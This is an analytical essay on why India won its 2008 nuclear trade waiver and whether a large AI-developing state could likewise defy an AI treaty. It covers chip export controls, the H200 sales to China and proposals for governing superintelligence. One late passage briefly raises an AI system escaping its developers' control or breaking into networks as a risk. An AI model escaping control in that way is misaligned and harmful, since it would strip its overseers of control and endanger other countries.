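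India's resilience to sanctions does not explain the nuclear trade waiver well. By 2005 India was short of uranium, so the restrictions on nuclear trade were the one penalty that clearly hurt it. The cost to exporters does not explain the waiver well either, because American companies had no nuclear sales to India to lose.

### Thirty-four years of being large

Population alone explains very little about the exemption, because India was already the world's second most populous country when it tested a nuclear device in 1974, and exporters did not exempt it until 2008.

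In 1974 India was poor, traded little and had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, while Washington was improving its relations with China. By 2005 India's economy was open and growing quickly, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and some of Bush's senior officials wanted a counterweight to China.

India's isolation was less complete than the long wait suggests, since Carter had kept fuel going to Tarapur partly for strategic reasons. Cavanna, who used newly declassified archives, concludes that whenever geopolitics and non-proliferation conflicted in India and Pakistan, American leaders of both parties put geopolitics first. Strategic value had therefore helped India before, but it secured only fuel for one power station in 1980, compared with an exemption from the rule in 2008.

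The timing of the offer is the best evidence for the strategic explanation. India's restraint and its refusal to disarm were both decades old by 2005, so they can't explain why the offer came then, but American interest in a partnership was new.

### What friendly states usually got

No country had previously gained this kind of exemption by being strategically valuable. In *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, the historian Or Rabinowitz studied what Israel, South Africa and Pakistan did gain from their strategic value in dealings with the United States during the Cold War.

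In September 1969 the Nixon administration reached an informal understanding with Israel. According to Rajiv's (2015) review of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, Israel would not reveal its capability by testing, and the United States would leave its nuclear programme alone. Historians had usually treated this as a one-off favour to a close ally. Rabinowitz argues that it was the first of three such deals, followed by similar ones with Pakistan and South Africa. The book draws on prospect theory, the finding in psychology that people will take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

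Scholars disagree about how much the United States gave away. Rajiv describes Washington as turning a blind eye. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) uses declassified documents and interviews to argue that Washington first tried to stop all three programmes and, when that failed, bargained for smaller concessions, such as no tests, no public announcement and no transfer of nuclear material to other countries.

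Several historians and political scientists assess that argument in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Julia Macdonald accepts that the United States did more to restrain its friends than people had thought, but not that it was as strict with them as with other states. Hal Brands quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, who said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". This is hard to reconcile with the view that American opposition was constant.

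India was not part of these bargains. Rabinowitz covers it in a separate chapter, which *Roundtable on Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (Gavin, Kampani and colleagues, 2015) describes in a summary as a study of missing leverage. India was neither an ally nor an enemy, so Washington had little to offer it or threaten it with. Like those bargains, the 2008 arrangement left India with its weapons and with something to lose if it tested again. But India had already tested twice, made its commitments in public, and received reactors and fuel in return, whereas Israel, South Africa and Pakistan had mostly got American silence.

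### Why not Israel?

Israel was a much closer partner of the United States than India was, but it received no such exemption from the NSG. The Israeli historian Avner Cohen (2008) asked why in *Why India and Not Israel?*, a newspaper article published shortly after India's waiver. He saw the waiver as proof that the Bush administration could still impose its will abroad on matters it considered important. By that reasoning, the administration did not consider a waiver for Israel important enough.

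When Israel proposed its general criteria to the NSG in 2007, a senior Israeli official denied that the country was seeking its own waiver and said it wanted rules that would help it build safe power stations, according to Ynetnews. The United States made clear that Israel would not get the same treatment as India, The Media Line reported.

Israel's case shows that strategic value was not enough to win an exemption. Israel may have failed to get one for several reasons. It had no nuclear power stations, so it offered exporters a tiny market. Its neighbours would have protested loudly. It was also a firm American partner already, whereas Bush's officials hoped the nuclear deal would bring India closer.

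Israel's secrecy probably mattered too. Miller argues in Saunders and colleagues that the United States reacted less strongly to Israel's weapons than to the Chinese and Indian tests because Israel never tested openly. Other countries could not be sure what it had, so they felt less pressure to respond. Secrecy would also have made a waiver like India's very awkward. India had to list its civilian facilities, which meant admitting that others were not civilian, whereas Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

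### Good conduct or power?

Defenders of the waiver say that India earned it by keeping its weapons technology to itself, while Pakistan, whose technology had spread, got none.

The comparison with Pakistan supports this argument as an explanation of the waiver but not of the earlier relief from sanctions, because the full extent of Pakistan's exports became public only in 2004, after the sanctions had ended. The revelations may also have made India's restraint look more valuable, which would help explain why it counted in 2005 when it had brought India so little benefit in the previous thirty years.

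But other countries had behaved better than India and got no exception. Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the NPT for decades without testing a weapon, and in the 1990s they accepted full-scope safeguards and then joined the treaty. South Africa built several bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty too. All three can now buy reactors, but only on terms that India refused.

These countries did not need an exception, since they had no weapons to keep from inspectors. But that is also why they resented India's: they had given up more than India did and received roughly the same trade. Talbott had this in mind in 1998, when he said sanctions were partly meant to "keep faith" with the many countries that had renounced nuclear weapons they could have built.

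Israel's proposal also weakens the argument that good conduct explains the exemption. If Washington had wanted to reward conduct, it could have supported general criteria and let any country that met them qualify. The Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* points out that Israel's criteria exposed shortcomings in India's case. Israel had also signed the test ban treaty, which India would not sign. Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) later argued for applying common criteria to all three countries, saying that the exemption for India had damaged the credibility of the non-proliferation system.

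American officials reasonably objected to general criteria because Pakistan might one day meet them, and the United States would then be bound to trade with it. Still, their decision to make an exception for one named country suggests that India's conduct was only part of the reason. A coalition of disarmament groups quoted by Bidwai complained that the waiver divided countries into "good" and "bad" proliferators. The complaint is fair, since governments that benefited from the trade decided which countries belonged in each group.

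Even the official case for India often included its size. Ynetnews reported that the United States and Britain, in arguing for India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), cited its commitment to non-proliferation and the scale of its civilian nuclear industry. Of the two, a small country could match only the commitment.

India's restraint was probably a requirement for the waiver. If India had sold centrifuges to Libya, Burns could not have justified denying Pakistan the same deal, and the governments that held out in Vienna would have had a much stronger reason to refuse. But other countries offered India nuclear trade only once it had something else they wanted.

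### A bomb that nobody could take away

Talbott hoped in 1998 that India might eventually disarm, while Bush's officials assumed it would not and so had less reason to withhold trade. The specialists Marvin Miller and Lawrence Scheinman made a similar argument in *Israel, India, and Pakistan* about all three countries outside the treaty. They thought none was likely to disarm soon and that the United States should draw them further into the non-proliferation system.

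That argument applies equally to Pakistan and Israel, so it can't explain why only India got the waiver. It doesn't fully explain why sanctions were lifted either, since North Korea remains under sanctions even though no penalty has removed its weapons. However, other governments have more reason to keep punishing North Korea, because it is an open enemy of the United States and left the NPT after joining it.

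Sanctions can also serve a purpose even when they cannot disarm their target. In the speech about keeping faith, which Morrow and Carriere quote, Talbott also said that the law required the sanctions and that they discouraged other countries from testing. None of these reasons depended on India giving up its bomb. Washington lifted the sanctions anyway because it decided that other interests mattered more.

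### Two parliaments and 45 governments

This comparison has so far left out disagreements within each country. Dinshaw Mistry's book *The US-India Nuclear Agreement* (2014), a history of the diplomacy between 2005 and 2008, argues that domestic politics considerably impeded the deal and could have stopped it. Negotiations moved forward when leaders overcame opposition at home, and that opposition shaped the deal's conditions.

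The voting record supports Mistry. American legislators added a provision ending cooperation if India tested again, and India's nuclear scientists insisted on keeping the breeder reactors closed to inspectors. In July 2008 Singh's government survived a confidence vote by 19 votes. Had it lost, India would never have got its waiver, yet all five explanations would still have applied, so they can explain why an exemption was possible but not why it passed.

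The deal also needed the agreement of the other NSG members, including China, and most of them had no interest in strengthening India against China. Strategic value therefore explains why the United States offered the deal, but the NSG's final decision depended on trade, pressure and members' reluctance to stand alone.

A powerful sponsor was essential but not always enough. China supplied Pakistan with reactors but never won it a waiver. The United States got India its waiver in 2008 but could not get India into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. According to the Carnegie Endowment, members disagreed that year about whether to admit India and on what conditions. Carnegie also said the 2008 exception had drawn criticism that hurt the group's standing with countries that had given up nuclear weapons.

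By then India's relations with Washington no longer depended much on Pakistan. In *Explaining Negotiations*, a review of Mistry's book, Vishwanathan (2015) counts this separation among the deal's main results. Congress had eased the sanctions on both countries together, but from 2005 American officials dealt with India separately.

### Conditions that came together

Lifting the sanctions required much less than the trade waiver. Pakistan got its sanctions lifted despite a weak economy and few supporters in Congress, and its help in Afghanistan was enough to remove the last penalties.

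The waiver seems to have needed all of the conditions below. Only India has ever received it, so we can't test this by looking at a recipient that lacked one of them. The cases of Israel and Pakistan can show that a single advantage was not enough, but not how much each advantage mattered or whether more of one could make up for the lack of another.

- **India could outlast the penalties and keep its weapons.** The evidence for this is fairly good. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States and gave up their programmes, while India held out for decades.
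- **The United States wanted a partnership that it did not yet have.** The timing supports this, and so does the contrast with Israel. But officials denied in public that the deal was aimed at China, so the evidence about their motives is mostly indirect.
- **India had not spread its weapons technology.** Pakistan's failure suggests that this was necessary. Pakistan was also a smaller market and a less attractive long-term partner, so its case doesn't prove the point.
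- **Other exporters expected to gain, or did not care enough to refuse.** This is clear for France and Russia. For the last holdouts it rests largely on what unnamed diplomats told reporters.
- **Leaders in Washington and Delhi were willing to fight for the deal at home.** American law required approval by Congress, and Singh needed to keep his majority. Whether different leaders would have taken the same risks is a guess.

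## Could a large AI-developing state follow India's path?

No binding international agreement limits the development of advanced AI, so no state has been in India's position. Suppose most governments agree on a limit, but one large state refuses to accept it, or accepts it and cheats. The others stop selling it AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems. Some years later they resume trade, and the state keeps everything it built in the meantime.

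A state hoping to follow India's path would probably do better to refuse to join an AI treaty than to join and cheat. India never joined the NPT, so its officials could say that its tests had broken no treaty. North Korea, which joined the NPT and later left, is still under sanctions.

Governments have only begun to discuss limits on AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, spoke about rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By September, Axios reported, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race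 has a new front* (2026).

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Neither set of talks has produced a limit that a state could break or a penalty for breaking it.

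### Selling chips to a rival

American controls on AI chip exports to China are the closest existing test of what might happen, though an imperfect one, because China had broken no AI agreement when the controls were imposed. The United States wanted to slow a rival, so the controls resemble the old restrictions on nuclear exports more than the sanctions that followed India's 1998 tests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them on 7 October 2022. It extended them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within the limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later,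 according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, and now they would judge each application separately. The rule set conditions:

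- the exporter could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States;
- the sales could not delay American orders;
- an independent American laboratory had to test samples before export;
- the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

These conditions work like facility safeguards because they apply to the American chips but not to any Chinese chips in the next building. They also share the weakness that critics found in the India deal, where imported uranium could free Indian uranium for bombs. A Chinese company that moves its ordinary customers onto H200s frees its other chips for military work, and an inspector could check every H200 without detecting the shift.

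Few of the chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*), so Washington was not holding the chips back.

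China was the main obstacle. By August it was admitting limited numbers of H200 chips under its own case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware (quoted in Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

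Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that its forecasts no longer included any such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

That same week Washington tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed that a Chinese-owned company abroad needed a licence to receive such chips, but it did not cover renting them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, announced a rule on remote access, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

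According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence under the rule since 19 November if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands that a leading developer uses.

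### What moved Washington

The three usual explanations for such reversals are lost sales, fear of retaliation and strategy. Strategy best explains the original controls, since American companies lost sales from the start.

The H20 reversal looks more like a trade. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that it was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China dominates. A second case that autumn also points to retaliation. The United States extended its restrictions to the affiliates of listed foreign companies, and China responded with broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its new controls too.

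India could survive American sanctions in 1998, but it never had the means to cause parts shortages in American factories. A state with those means may not have to wait until sanctions against it fail.

Money mattered more in the H200 decision. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, Technopolis News reports. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. But the terms still reflected strategic concerns, because the rule allowed only a chip that was no longer Nvidia's best and limited how many China could buy.

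The administration accepted the risk that its new rule of November 2026 would hurt a leading American company because it thought Chinese developers were escaping the controls. Revenue cannot explain the decision, since the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. The 1998 sanctions cost the whole Indian economy far less, even by the Indian government's own estimate of $1.5 billion a year.

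China's record so far partly supports the idea that a large AI state could follow India's path. China obtained relief in 2025 without agreeing to any limit on its AI, much as India did without limiting its arsenal. But a single government granted China's relief by changing its own rules, and could withdraw it the same way. India's nuclear exemption needed the consent of 45 governments and is harder to withdraw.

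### India's quota and its partnership

The United States has recently treated India quite differently from China on AI chip exports. In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Close allies could buy freely and China could buy almost nothing. Other countries, including India, each got a quota for 2025 to 2027, after which officials would refuse sales by default, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, Sahu and Rao (2025) calculated how many chips India could have bought, measured in H100s.

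| Route | Limit in H100s or their equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, for the whole country | 50,000 until 2027, or 100,000 if India signed an agreement with the United States |
| A data-centre company that Washington had approved | 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 |
| Small orders without a licence | 1,700 a year for each company |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the approved companies had their own allocations, which did not count against the country's quota. India's government then planned to deploy only 10,000 to 18,000 chips, so the quota would have hurt the country's standing before it limited its supply. In return for the larger allocations, Sahu and Rao expected Washington to ask for strict security, supply chains free of Chinese equipment and a foreign policy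 close to its own. Congress had sought much the same foreign policy alignment from India in the Hyde Act.

The quota never took effect. The rule dates from 15 January 2025, and companies were due to start complying on 15 May. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that officials would not enforce it. The bureau formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access.

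India's importance does not explain this change. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Industry, allies and experts had all criticised it, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule*. The law firm O'Melveny lists Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the other countries that escaped a quota. Washington then drafted another worldwide tiered system and withdrew it in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

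Strategy and markets explain what came next much better. In February, India and the United States promised a significant increase in trade in AI chips, and India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *United States India Joint Statement* (2026). On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure the supply of minerals and chips, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026).

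The two governments also signed an AI partnership based on "trusted collaboration, economic security, and free enterprise" (Kerala Kaumudi, *Crucial joint announcement India and the US emerging as key strategic partners*). The foreign policy scholar Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thinks Washington wanted India's engineers, data and large market, and a supply chain less dependent on China. This followed a year of quarrels over tariffs and over Trump's part in the conflict between India and Pakistan.

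The parallel with 2005 is close enough that officials now mention nuclear energy and AI together. Pandey reports in *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official* that in July 2026 Paul Kapur, a US assistant secretary of state, described growing cooperation with India on civil nuclear energy and "trusted AI". Kapur was at a meeting with Condoleezza Rice, who had proposed the new relationship in Delhi in 2005.

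But India had not defied anyone over AI, so its case shows how Washington treats a country it wants as a partner. Even that treatment has limits. India signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains in mid-November (Free Press Journal, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*), but the declaration gives no signatory automatic access to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026).

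Singapore signed the same declaration on 15 November. Four days later the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, because it suspected that chips were reaching China through them. India was not one of the five. As with India's nuclear exemption, being a partner was not enough to secure access for a country that Washington thought might pass the technology on.

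### What the proposals would do to a holdout

People who have drafted plans for controlling advanced AI disagree about whether a powerful state could be allowed to stay outside such an agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. In its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Members would track AI chips, check how they were used, and ban some research.

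Under MIRI's agreement, members would enforce the rules against outsiders, starting by withholding chips and going as far as sabotage or force if they considered a project dangerous. An exemption like India's would defeat the agreement's purpose, because MIRI thinks a single superintelligent system might kill everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive one more state with a few dozen bombs.

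The plan needs both the United States and China to lead, so it includes no way to deal with either as a holdout. MIRI itself accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that even without a treaty, the major powers will deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence. If one of them tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also proposes keeping chips and powerful models away from terrorists and rogue states.

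Here the enforcers are rival governments acting out of fear. A holdout can trade without anyone's permission, but it has to avoid sabotage or make sabotage too dangerous to try. A nuclear-armed state would have an advantage, because few governments would bomb a data centre in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. India never faced a serious attempt to destroy its reactors.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in technology and security, reject the nuclear comparison on which both plans partly depend. They argued in 2025 that non-proliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology with thousands of civilian uses and spreads much more easily than the means to make a nuclear bomb. They would rather have national regulators and existing international bodies regulate particular uses, sector by sector. A state would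 then have no single regime to defy or rejoin.

No government will give up AI as most governments gave up nuclear weapons, but a narrow agreement would not require that. It could leave ordinary AI alone and limit only the largest training runs, which need vast numbers of chips. The chip controls show that one government can restrict the supply of these chips for years, even if some get through.

### An explosion and a training run

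Other governments knew about India's 1974 nuclear test within hours. Scientists can detect an underground blast of that size from thousands of kilometres away, and India also announced it. American law could therefore use a nuclear test as a trigger for sanctions.

A training run gives no comparable signal. A government can recognise a large data centre from satellite images by its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but a company training a new model uses much the same chips and electricity as one answering customers' questions. A developer can also spread the work over several sites. For this reason, the American rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres as one, but it still depends on what the exporter knows about the customer.

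Violations of chip controls may be discovered only after a model is finished. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia chips that China was not allowed to buy, and some of the training may have happened in other countries. If the report is right, the controls did not stop the training in time.

Even if inspectors saw the training run, they might disagree about whether it broke an AI limit. India called its first nuclear explosion peaceful, and a state accused of a violation could say it had only improved an old model, or had run several small experiments that did not add up to a large one. The model would already exist by the time governments settled the dispute.

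A state that could develop AI in secret would find Israel's path more tempting than India's. It could train a powerful system, say nothing and leave others unsure whether to respond. It would escape some penalties, but it could not easily ask for a formal exemption without admitting that it had the system.

### Reasons to expect forgiveness

Exporters would press much harder for trade to resume than they did in 1998, when American companies had little business in India. Critics quoted by Technopolis News attribute up to 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. A ban on sales to a large AI-developing state would cost identifiable companies money every quarter.

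The countries likely to write an AI agreement are also the leading developers. If the United States and China set limits that preserved their lead, other countries could fairly repeat India's old complaint that the rules divide the world into haves and have-nots. A country that refused to join would find sympathy, and perhaps suppliers, among governments that thought the rules unjust. The United States and China might also want exceptions for themselves, which would make it awkward to refuse one to another country.

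Penalties also cannot undo what a state has learned. The core of a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The state's engineers would keep their knowledge, as India's scientists did, and other governments would again ask what they gained by refusing to trade.

However, this comparison slightly overstates the strength of an AI state's position. India's bombs from the 1990s would still destroy a city, but an AI model needs chips to run, and rivals may overtake it within months. If a state kept its model but lost its supply of chips, the model would lose value over time, so the state would need trade to resume much more urgently than India's weapons programme ever did.

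### Reasons to expect a harder line

Uranium had many sellers, and India could mine some of its own. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that TSMC needs. If their governments agreed to refuse a buyer, no other country could take over the supply, as France did for India in 1982. China is trying to change this, and its chips are already replacing American ones at home, so these governments' advantage may not last.

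Fear could matter even more. India's weapons threatened Pakistan and perhaps China, so Ireland or New Zealand could accept them without feeling much less safe. But an AI system that escaped its developers' control, or helped its owner break into other countries' networks, could harm the governments deciding on the exemption. They would be unlikely to accept that risk in exchange for sales. This holds only if they believe in the danger, and the sale of H200 chips to China suggests that in late 2025 Washington worried more about losing a race than about that danger.

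The timetable would also be much shorter. India had 34 years between its first test and the waiver to build a record of restraint and become a valuable partner. An AI holdout would have no such record after two or three years, so other governments would have to judge it by its promises, which are hardest to check when inspectors cannot easily detect a breach.

Speed could also help the holdout by leaving the enforcers too little time to organise. The United States and its partners took eighteen years after 1974 to agree on full-scope safeguards. If they were as slow with AI, the state could finish its system before they imposed any joint penalty.

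### China, India and a Gulf state

China is the country best able to outlast penalties. It has its own chip industry and a huge home market, and its control of rare earths lets it hurt the states that punish it. But Washington made the deal with India because it wanted to build India up, and it has no wish to do the same for China, which it sees as its main rival. Chinese companies also release many powerful models for anyone to download. If an agreement counted this as spreading dangerous technology, China would lack the record of restraint that helped India.

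China is therefore more likely to bargain as an equal than to receive an exemption. A closer precedent is its own position in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised it as a nuclear power even though it had not signed. Any serious AI agreement would have to offer China acceptable terms from the start, so China would not need to follow India's path.

India today has the opposite problem. It is popular in Washington, has a large market and has not been caught passing chips on to others. If it defied an AI agreement, many American officials would look for a reason to excuse it. But it could hardly build the forbidden system. Although India made its own plutonium, it has to import advanced chips. In early 2025 a single American cluster, belonging to the AI company xAI, had 100,000 H100 chips, several times what India's government planned for the whole country.

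That makes India's position in AI more like South Korea's nuclear position in the 1970s, when a supplier's threat was enough to make Seoul back down. The more American chips India installs under the new partnership, the more it would lose by defying Washington. This would change if India learned to make advanced chips itself, but that would take many years.

A Gulf state such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates has money, cheap energy and strategic value. The Emirates and Qatar belong to Pax Silica, according to Arab News. But the United States supplies both the chips and much of the region's military protection. The November 2026 rule also restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states, so Washington can stop deliveries at any time.

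A Gulf government would do better to bargain before breaking any rules. Saudi Arabia did this in its 2026 nuclear agreement, winning a possible route to enrichment while staying in the NPT. In AI, a Gulf government could offer investment and data centre sites in exchange for looser conditions, and hint that China might be a willing supplier. The hint would be more persuasive once China had good chips to spare.
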